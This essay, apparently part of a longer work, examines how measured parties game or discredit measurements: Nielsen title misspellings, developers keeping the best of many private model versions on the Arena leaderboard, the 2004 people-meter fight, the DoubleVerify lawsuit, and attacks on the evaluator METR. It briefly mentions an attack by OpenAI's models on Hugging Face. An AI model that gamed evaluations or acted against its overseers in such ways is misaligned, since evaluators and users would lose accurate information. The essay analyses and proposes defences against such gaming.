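US television networks have misspelled the titles of their news programmes on nights with weak ratings to keep those broadcasts out of the programmes' Nielsen averages. NBC did this 14 times in the 2016–17 season, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Awful Announcing's *NBC, ABC, CBS used Nielsen-fooling news name changes*. ABC complained when NBC misspelled a whole week of broadcasts, but ABC and CBS had used the same trick. NBC said it had broken no rules. Nielsen does let networks retitle a programme when a holiday or sporting event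 distorts its audience, but CinemaBlend's *TV Networks Are Purposely Misspelling Names To Avoid Bad Nielsen Ratings* describes networks abusing this allowance on ordinary nights with weak ratings. The practice continued after the publicity, and Adweek reported that ABC's *Good Morning America* left all of Christmas week out of its average in 2019.

A fair exception for holidays has to be set before anyone knows the ratings. Nielsen could publish a list of excluded dates each autumn and apply it to every network at almost no cost. It can do this because it calculates the averages, but the networks are its largest customers, and all three used the loophole.

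### Twenty-seven tries at one leaderboard

Arena gave AI developers a similar opportunity. A developer could test several versions of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, see the scores in private, and release whichever did best. Singh and colleagues investigated this practice using records of two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves in early 2025 to find out whose models were behind the anonymous labels.

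"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena's main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models had done less well on Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

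Private testing can raise a published score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose they all have the same true score, and each measured score differs from it by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 10 points. If the developer publishes the highest score without collecting any more votes, its expected error depends on the number of versions:

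| Versions tested | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point lead means winning only about 53 per cent of votes, but it can move a system up several places where scores are close together.

The assumed error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the gap was expected statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise when it enters many versions and keeps the highest score.

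LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Noise alone would produce a 100-point gain from 10 versions only if the standard error were about 65 points, far more than in the researchers' own experiment.

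LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what a simple calculation predicts. With *n* votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good versions would then score about 14 points too high.

Votes collected after the choice reduce the bias, as LMArena also said. If LMArena combines 1,200 old votes with 1,200 new ones, a 20-point overstatement falls to about 10. With 10,800 new votes, it falls to 2. But by then the developer has already received launch-day coverage based on the inflated score.

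In practice the versions differ, and LMArena argued that it is good to help developers find the one people like best. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner's measured score will then be about 28 points above the group's average, and on average half of that lead will be real. Users get a better model, but its score on the leaderboard is still about 14 points too high. A competitor allowed only one entry gets neither the chance to pick a better version nor the inflated score.

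### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, the share of questions they received rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, against 3.3 per cent for Reka's.

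LMArena said that the study had undercounted open models and that their share was 40.9 per cent. Most of this disagreement is about which models to label open. The study counted models with published weights (29.7 per cent) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9 per cent), and together they make up 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that it treated every developer alike. It said that, counting tests of image models, it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

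An equal right to submit models is worth more to developers that can train many versions. A university laboratory that can afford to train only one gains little from permission to enter 27. The policy may have been fair in the sense LMArena meant while still favouring companies that were already ahead.

The study's finding on retired models is less clearly about favouritism. Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired about 88 per cent of open-weight models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones, which isn't an enormous difference. Its failure to disclose most of these retirements was a bigger problem, because Arena infers how two models compare from the opponents they have in common. If users start asking harder programming questions after a model retires, its old results no longer show how it would do against today's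 opponents, and the scores of models that once competed with it can shift too.

### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes, and Arena has made some of them. It now publishes a list of retired models. Since July 2025 it has also given less weight to models that appear often, so that their extra comparisons don't dominate the calculation. It still shows new and leading models more often than others.

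LMArena's main change to private testing is a label on the resulting scores. It first proposed marking a score as provisional only when a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Under the stricter rule it adopted in September 2025, any model it tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until enough fresh votes have come in. But the policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough or commit Arena to discarding the earlier ones.

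Arena has not adopted the two changes that would do most to stop developers from selecting their best-scoring version. Developers may still test multiple versions, "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated maximum, and they receive the results privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased model during a test, although Arena won't stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Arena's published history of past scores is useful for studying the selected models, but it doesn't show how many other versions were tested and rejected.

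### What the defences cost

Each defence needs somebody with the authority to impose it, and that is often a different organisation from the one that runs the test.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost | Who needs the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Training on the answers | Outsiders can't find faulty questions | A benchmark owner independent of developers |
| Concealed panels and voters | Bribery and organised voting | Outsiders can't check the sample | The ratings company or leaderboard, with courts to punish bribery |
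| A limit on submissions | Keeping the luckiest of many scores | Developers get less feedback before release | The leaderboard |
| Publication of every result | Hiding bad nights and failed versions | Developers reveal unfinished work | The leaderboard or ratings company |
| Random re-tests | Special versions made for the test | More votes or computing time | An evaluator with access the developer can't easily withdraw |

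Singh and colleagues suggested letting each developer test three versions at a time, which would cut the expected overstatement from 20 points to about 8. But a developer could still test nine batches of three in turn and keep the best of all 27. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover every version tested before a release. Even then, developers could dispute whether a slightly altered model was a new version or a new product.

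Publishing every result would deal with this better, but developers might stop testing early drafts if competitors could study them. Arena could instead publish the number of versions tested and the spread of their scores when a model is released, without describing the versions. Readers could then judge how much of the winning score might be due to luck.

A simpler remedy is for Arena to let developers test as many versions as they like, then discard every vote cast before they choose one. The chosen version would start with no votes, so earlier luck couldn't raise its score. Arena can already do this. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The drawback is a delay of perhaps a few weeks before a new model has a reliable score, at the time when its developer most wants one. The developer would also keep the questions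 it had collected from users during testing.

Random re-tests detect large substitutions well but small ones badly. Arena would need about 2,400 votes on each of the tested and released versions for a 20-point difference between them to equal two standard errors. The tester also has to look like an ordinary customer, because a developer that recognises the account could serve it a better model.

Arena can impose any of these rules on its own leaderboard, but it sells services to the developers it would be restricting, and they can advertise a different ranking if they find the rules too strict. No leaderboard operator can see what a developer does with a model before submitting it. A developer can run a public benchmark 27 times on its own machines, with a different version of the model or different instructions each time, and report only one score. Somebody has to read the developer's records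 to count the runs. Auditors in Illinois could do so from 2028, but only if the developer's own safety framework promised to disclose every run.

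## How measured parties attack unfavourable results

A measured party that can't improve a poor result can try to discredit it. Broadcasters have cancelled subscriptions, run public campaigns, asked legislators to intervene, gone to court, and accused ratings companies of bias. In 2026 the staff and donors of AI evaluators became targets too. Attackers usually have something to gain, and the measurements they attack usually have real faults, so neither fact settles a dispute.

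### What the local people meters showed

In 2004 Nielsen was preparing to change how it measured television audiences in the largest American cities. The old method used meters on television sets to record what was being watched and paper diaries to record who was watching. The new local people meters recorded both electronically.

The Los Angeles Times' *Political Opposites Costar in a TV Ratings Drama* reported that, in early results, Fox's local stations appeared to have smaller audiences than previously thought. The stations showed relatively many programmes aimed at African Americans, and Fox, which belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, concluded that the new panel undercounted black viewers. Nielsen thought many of those viewers had moved to cable channels such as Black Entertainment Television (BET), whose ratings had soared. BET endorsed the meters, which were good for its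 business.

Both explanations were plausible. Someone filling in a diary days later may remember a favourite programme on a big station and forget half an hour on a cable channel. A panel that loses data from black households can also make those households' favourite programmes look less popular.

### The Don't Count Us Out coalition

The Don't Count Us Out coalition campaigned against the meters. Leaders of the Hispanic Federation and of the New York branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, attended its launch. According to HispanicAd's *Don't Count Us Out Coalition Rallies To Raise Awareness* (2004), the coalition wanted Nielsen to delay the meters until somebody had assessed them independently. It said that a test in New York in February 2004 had undercounted the top programmes among black and Latino viewers by as much as 25 per cent, and that several programmes had lost more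 than 60 per cent. Calling these differences an undercount assumed that the old figures were right.

News Corporation was behind much of this. SourceWatch's *Don't Count Us Out*, citing the National Journal, says the company hired three public relations firms, which organised the coalition. One of them, the Glover Park Group, later advertised the work on its website. MediaPost's *Real Media Riffs* (2005) quotes the firm as saying that News Corporation had asked it "to devise a campaign to fight back". The firm said it had enlisted community activists, and it described rallies, advertisements, telephone calls and e-mails. The calls and e-mails shut down Nielsen's switchboard, according to a passage from the firm's website that Nielsen quoted in Daily Research News Online.

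In Next TV's *Glover Park*, a member of the coalition replied that it had "always readily discussed" the money and logistical help it received from News Corporation. But MediaPost's *Real Media Riffs* (2004) described the coalition as "anything but transparent" about its main backer, even as the coalition criticised Nielsen for withholding information about its samples.

The funding doesn't show that the activists were insincere, because they had their own reason to worry about an undercount. It could lead broadcasters to make fewer programmes for minority audiences. Civil rights leaders also disagreed about the meters. Daily Research News Online's *Jackson Backing People Meters* (2004) reported that the Reverend Jesse Jackson had endorsed them as more accurate and "a step in the right direction".

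### What the auditors found

The New York meters also had flaws unrelated to News Corporation's motives. The MRC's television committee reviewed an audit by Ernst & Young and voted on 27 May 2004 to withhold accreditation, and the denial followed the next day. George Ivie of the MRC later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the problems included errors in recording panellists' race and origin, trouble with the meters, and too many "faults", meaning homes or people whose data Nielsen couldn't use on a given day. Faults were also more common in some groups than in others.

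Nielsen rejected calls to wait until December. It offered to keep the diaries running beside the meters for three months, and launched the new service in New York on 3 June. Ivie's testimony shows that it did much the same elsewhere:

| Market | Nielsen's launch | MRC's decision by July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 June 2004 | Conditional accreditation in October 2004, after two refusals |
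| Los Angeles | 8 July 2004 | Conditional accreditation in August 2004 |
| Chicago | 5 August 2004 | Conditional accreditation in October 2004 |
| San Francisco | 30 September 2004 | Full accreditation in May 2005 |
| Philadelphia | 30 June 2005 | Audit still under way |
| Washington | 30 June 2005 | Audit still under way |

In mid-June 2004 the Los Angeles Times published details from a leaked confidential audit. The MRC looked for the source and tightened its rules on how members could read and discuss audit reports. A leaker can choose which findings the public sees, and Nielsen couldn't publish the rest without the consent of the MRC and the auditors. Gale Metzger, a former Nielsen employee who had run his own ratings service, told the senators that audit reports should be open to all of a service's clients, a change that would have left much less to leak.

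The campaign may have damaged the sample. Ivie said publicity in New York could have influenced whether households took part. If black and Hispanic families turned Nielsen away because of the advertisements, the campaign worsened the undercount it was protesting. In June the MRC urged media companies to stop attacking Nielsen in public, and WARC reported that the MRC was about to rebuke Fox, one of its most influential members.

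### The Senate hearing of July 2005

The Senate held its first hearing on the meters on 15 July 2004, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementation of Nielsen Local People Meter TV Rating System* (2004) lists the witnesses. Senator Conrad Burns, who presided, told the two sides to settle the matter themselves, but they did not. By March 2005 the coalition had hired a full-time director and a prominent Washington lobbyist, according to MediaPost's *Anti-Nielsen Group Steps Up Efforts* (2005), and was pressing the Federal Trade Commission to clarify its authority over Nielsen. The commission told Burns that month that well-designed self-regulation could work faster and better than government rules.

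Burns then introduced his bill to make MRC accreditation compulsory. At the hearing on 27 July 2005, he said that the market should decide whether a particular company's ratings rose or fell, and that he cared about accuracy.

Patrick Mullen of Tribune Broadcasting, which owned 26 stations, gave the strongest evidence against the meters. On an average day in the week ending 10 July, Nielsen had no usable data from almost a third of the black and Hispanic men aged 18 to 34 in its New York panel. In Chicago, it had no usable data from almost a third of the panel's 443 African Americans. Only about a quarter of the New York households that Nielsen originally selected were contributing any data.

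Mullen also described how Nielsen responded to complaints. In May, Tribune and 17 other broadcasters asked Nielsen to postpone the launches in Philadelphia and Washington until the MRC judged the system reliable in cities that already had it. Nielsen replied the next day that requiring accreditation before launch raised antitrust concerns. The MRC suggested a meeting or mediation, and the broadcasters agreed to either. Nielsen refused both, calling mediation "unnecessarily cumbersome and time consuming".

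Kathy Crawford of MindShare, an agency that buys advertising time, called the fault rates "a red herring". She said that MRC members who complained about faults had regularly voted to accredit the older diary system, whose fault rates were higher. Up to 14 per cent of returned diaries were unusable, and some people never returned theirs. She pointed out that broadcasters had higher ratings under the diaries. Her clients also had an interest, because a station with a smaller measured audience has to charge them less.

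She objected to giving the MRC compulsory powers partly because a large media company could have four or five votes through its various networks and stations, while an advertiser had one. Five companies with five votes each would have held 25 of about 95 seats, well short of a majority on the full board but perhaps enough to delay a decision in a smaller committee.

Nielsen's chief executive, Susan Whiting, argued that compulsory accreditation would slow innovation "to a crawl", because a company would have to run an expensive new service without income while MRC members debated it. This would be hardest on a new competitor, but Nielsen had no serious competitor at the time and had already agreed to have future services audited before launch. Such audits, with results available to customers, would have addressed much of the broadcasters' complaint without letting them block a service indefinitely.

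The bill never became law. News Corporation later signed an eight-year contract with Nielsen, and the coalition, which had been silent for a year, issued a press release applauding the deal. MediaPost's *Don't Count Us Out Counts Nielsen Back In* called the statement inexplicable. The statement makes more sense if News Corporation's dispute had always been partly about its own terms with Nielsen.

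### Suing the people who publish

A company can also sue the measurer. In March 2025 Adalytics, a small research firm, published a report on companies that are supposed to keep online advertisements away from bots, automated programs that load web pages without anyone watching. Adalytics said its research suggested that advertisers had paid for advertisements shown to bots that openly identified themselves as bots. The report named several companies, including DoubleVerify, which sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising that May.

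Their dispute depends on when the filtering happens. Online advertisements are sold in auctions, and a verification company can block a bot before the bid or remove it from the count afterwards. Suppose an advertiser buys 1,000 showings and 50 go to bots that the first filter missed. If the second filter removes those 50 from the bill, the advertiser pays for only 950. A report could then be right that DoubleVerify let advertisements reach bots but wrong that its customers paid for those showings.

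DoubleVerify argues that Adalytics left out this "core fact", according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*. Adalytics replies that the report's title limited its scope to filtering before the bid, and that it never said DoubleVerify's customers had paid for specific advertisements shown to bots. Adalytics calls the case a "textbook effort by a large corporation" to shut down criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. The MRC's analysis supports DoubleVerify on the method. As MediaPost summarised it, Adalytics looked for bots when advertisements appeared, while the industry's standard is to filter them afterwards.

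On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang, of the federal court in Maryland, let the defamation and false advertising claims go ahead, as MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reported. He had doubts about parts of the case, according to the title of the legal commentary *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). At this stage a court normally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so he hasn't decided whether the report was false.

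DoubleVerify also faces a shareholder suit, described in PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*, alleging that it overbilled customers for bot traffic. The suit draws on Adalytics' research, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it could bring out billing records that would show whether DoubleVerify or Adalytics is right.

Courts have stopped some suits early. X Corp., owner of the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it, claiming that the nonprofit's research broke the platform's terms of service. The court dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). Google's letters to Barb over YouTube ratings relied on similar terms, but that dispute never came before a judge.

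Even a weak suit can influence what a small evaluator publishes. In the earlier calculation, leniency pays when the extra profit from renewal is larger than the expected loss from exposure, or (*a* − *b*)*V* > *dL*. If an honest report carries a probability *q* of a suit that costs *C* to defend, the condition becomes

(*a* − *b*)*V* + *qC* > *dL*

In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, honesty was better by $400,000. A 10 per cent chance of a $5 million legal defence adds $500,000 to the left side and makes leniency better by $100,000. The developer doesn't need to win, or even sue often, to have this effect. Insurance or a shared legal fund would reduce *C* for the evaluator, and a rule that made a failed claimant pay the defence's costs would discourage weak suits.

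### The charges against METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI companies should embed outside evaluators, and gave METR as an example. Within days critics were attacking METR from several directions.

Bass (2026), in a post on X, called for a congressional investigation. He wrote that the Good Ventures Foundation, which the investor Dustin Moskovitz funds, held Anthropic shares whose value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures pays for much of the work on AI risk, so Bass concluded that METR could not afford to harm Anthropic and was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

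Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a more political charge, comparing AI evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom it regards as partisan censors. It also objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government.

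The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has heavily funded AI safety, for promoting AI "doom". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

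In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these attacks because they want AI left unregulated. He accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. His argument has the same weakness as Bass's, since knowing who benefits from a claim doesn't show whether it is true.

Some of the ties are well documented. METR has disclosed its staff's friendships with employees of AI companies. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. SE Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders own Anthropic shares. He suspects that the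 donors always meant the money for METR but says he can't prove it.

METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies, though it does use their free tokens. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is relevant, but board appointments take time to arrange, so it would be more useful to know when the discussions began. AI companies and safety officials also say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well qualified to test its models. Both points are true, and they make the conflicts hard to avoid.

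METR has described its role more modestly than Amodei did. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim it provided meaningful oversight, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its work has grown a great deal since its informal pilots with those models, but it still has none of a bank supervisor's powers.

Another evaluator has closer financial ties to the developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all donated without conditions. Transluce is now reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests from inside the company. OpenAI might therefore worry less about Transluce being lenient than about its donors working for OpenAI's main rival. Nothing shows that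 the money has influenced Transluce's findings, and readers can consider the possibility only because Transluce published the figures.

### Quieter disputes with developers

The developers themselves have been more restrained. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR published the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix explaining the differences. This is a good way to handle a company's comments because readers can check whether the evaluator corrected a mistake or softened a criticism.

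METR's November finding was more embarrassing for Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its models twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slower pace. Anthropic doesn't appear to have attacked METR over the finding. METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

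Anthropic also needed a public campaign less than Fox did, because it could redact the evidence. Fox could complain about Nielsen's sample but couldn't remove the fault rates from an MRC audit. A developer that controls what an evaluator may publish can weaken an unwelcome result before it is published. A lack of public dispute therefore isn't strong evidence that the two sides agree.

### Telling a sound objection from an interested one

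An objection is more informative when the objector doesn't object to everything. Suppose one measurement method in five has a serious fault. If a network complains whenever its ratings fall, whether or not the method is sound, its complaint leaves the chance of a fault at 20 per cent. If it instead complains about 90 per cent of faulty methods but only 10 per cent of sound ones, a complaint raises the chance of a fault to 69 per cent.

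Advertisers and regulators can rarely calculate these rates, but they can ask four questions:

- Did the objector raise the problem before seeing the result? A late complaint may still be right, because some faults show up only in results.
- Does the objector apply the same standard to results it likes?
- Will it accept a re-test, and say in advance what outcome would change its mind?
- Is the fault large enough to explain the disputed result?

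In the people-meter dispute, the timing counts against Fox, because its conflict with Nielsen began after it saw the early figures. But after the Boston launch, well before the New York test, the MRC's television committee had asked Nielsen not to sell the new service in other cities without accreditation. So the request was sound, even though Fox later had a selfish reason to repeat it.

The broadcasters also applied their standard unevenly if, as Crawford said, they had accepted higher fault rates from a system that reported larger audiences for them. Their record on re-testing is better, since the coalition asked for an independent assessment and the broadcasters accepted mediation in 2005, while Nielsen refused it. But delay would have benefited the broadcasters anyway, because the old ratings were higher. A fairer test of their good faith would have been whether they agreed to accept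 the new ratings once the faults were fixed.

The size of the fault is the weakest part of their case. Suppose the February 2004 test lost data from a third of black panellists, about the proportion Mullen later reported for Chicago. If the missing panellists watched the same programmes as the others, the ratings would be less precise, with a standard error about 22 per cent larger, but no lower on average. For the missing data to explain a 25 per cent fall, the missing panellists would have to be twice as likely as the others to watch the programme, and for a 60 per cent fall, five and a half times as likely. The faults could plausibly account for some of the smaller falls, but the largest needed another explanation, such as errors in the diaries or in recording race, or the small samples behind individual programmes.

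The charge against METR passes the first test fairly well. Bass, SE Gyges and the Foundation for Freedom Online all published in September, weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so they weren't reacting to its findings. But METR had already investigated OpenAI's models, and some of its opponents in the AI industry may not have wanted to be investigated themselves.

The administration's position is hard to defend as even-handed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Anyone who distrusts an evaluator because its staff have friends at Anthropic should also distrust government testers who answer to politicians with an interest in the result. SE Gyges is more consistent, since he holds METR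 to the independence rules that accountants must already follow.

He also proposes a re-test, in which METR would hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. The review would show what ties METR has, but not whether they had changed any findings. An evaluator from outside the AI safety community could check for favouritism by repeating some of METR's tests on several developers' public models. If METR scored Anthropic's models 4 points higher than the second evaluator did, and OpenAI's 3 points higher, a difference in method would explain most of the gap, and at most about 1 point would suggest favouritism towards Anthropic. Booz Allen, a government contractor that already evaluates AI for clients, could do this work, though it would have a commercial reason to find fault with a competitor.

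Bass's theory is harder to test. He argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, which would lead to lenient reports, and that METR's donors profit from fear of AI, which would lead to alarming ones. If both kinds of report count as evidence of bias, no report could clear METR.

By SE Gyges's own figures, the $10 million grant he describes is about 0.1 per cent of the shares' $7.7 billion value. It would have been 2 per cent of the $500 million they were worth before they rose, so the donors could have afforded it without Anthropic's recent growth. METR could still hesitate to offend the donors, but the Foundation for Freedom Online's complaint about open borders has no clear connection to any result METR has published.

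The remaining ties matter more for some kinds of result than for others. If METR reports a benchmark score for a public model, anyone who doubts it can run the test again. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed relied on private evidence and its staff's judgement, so the staff's friendships with people at Anthropic are a much better reason to want a second opinion on that estimate.
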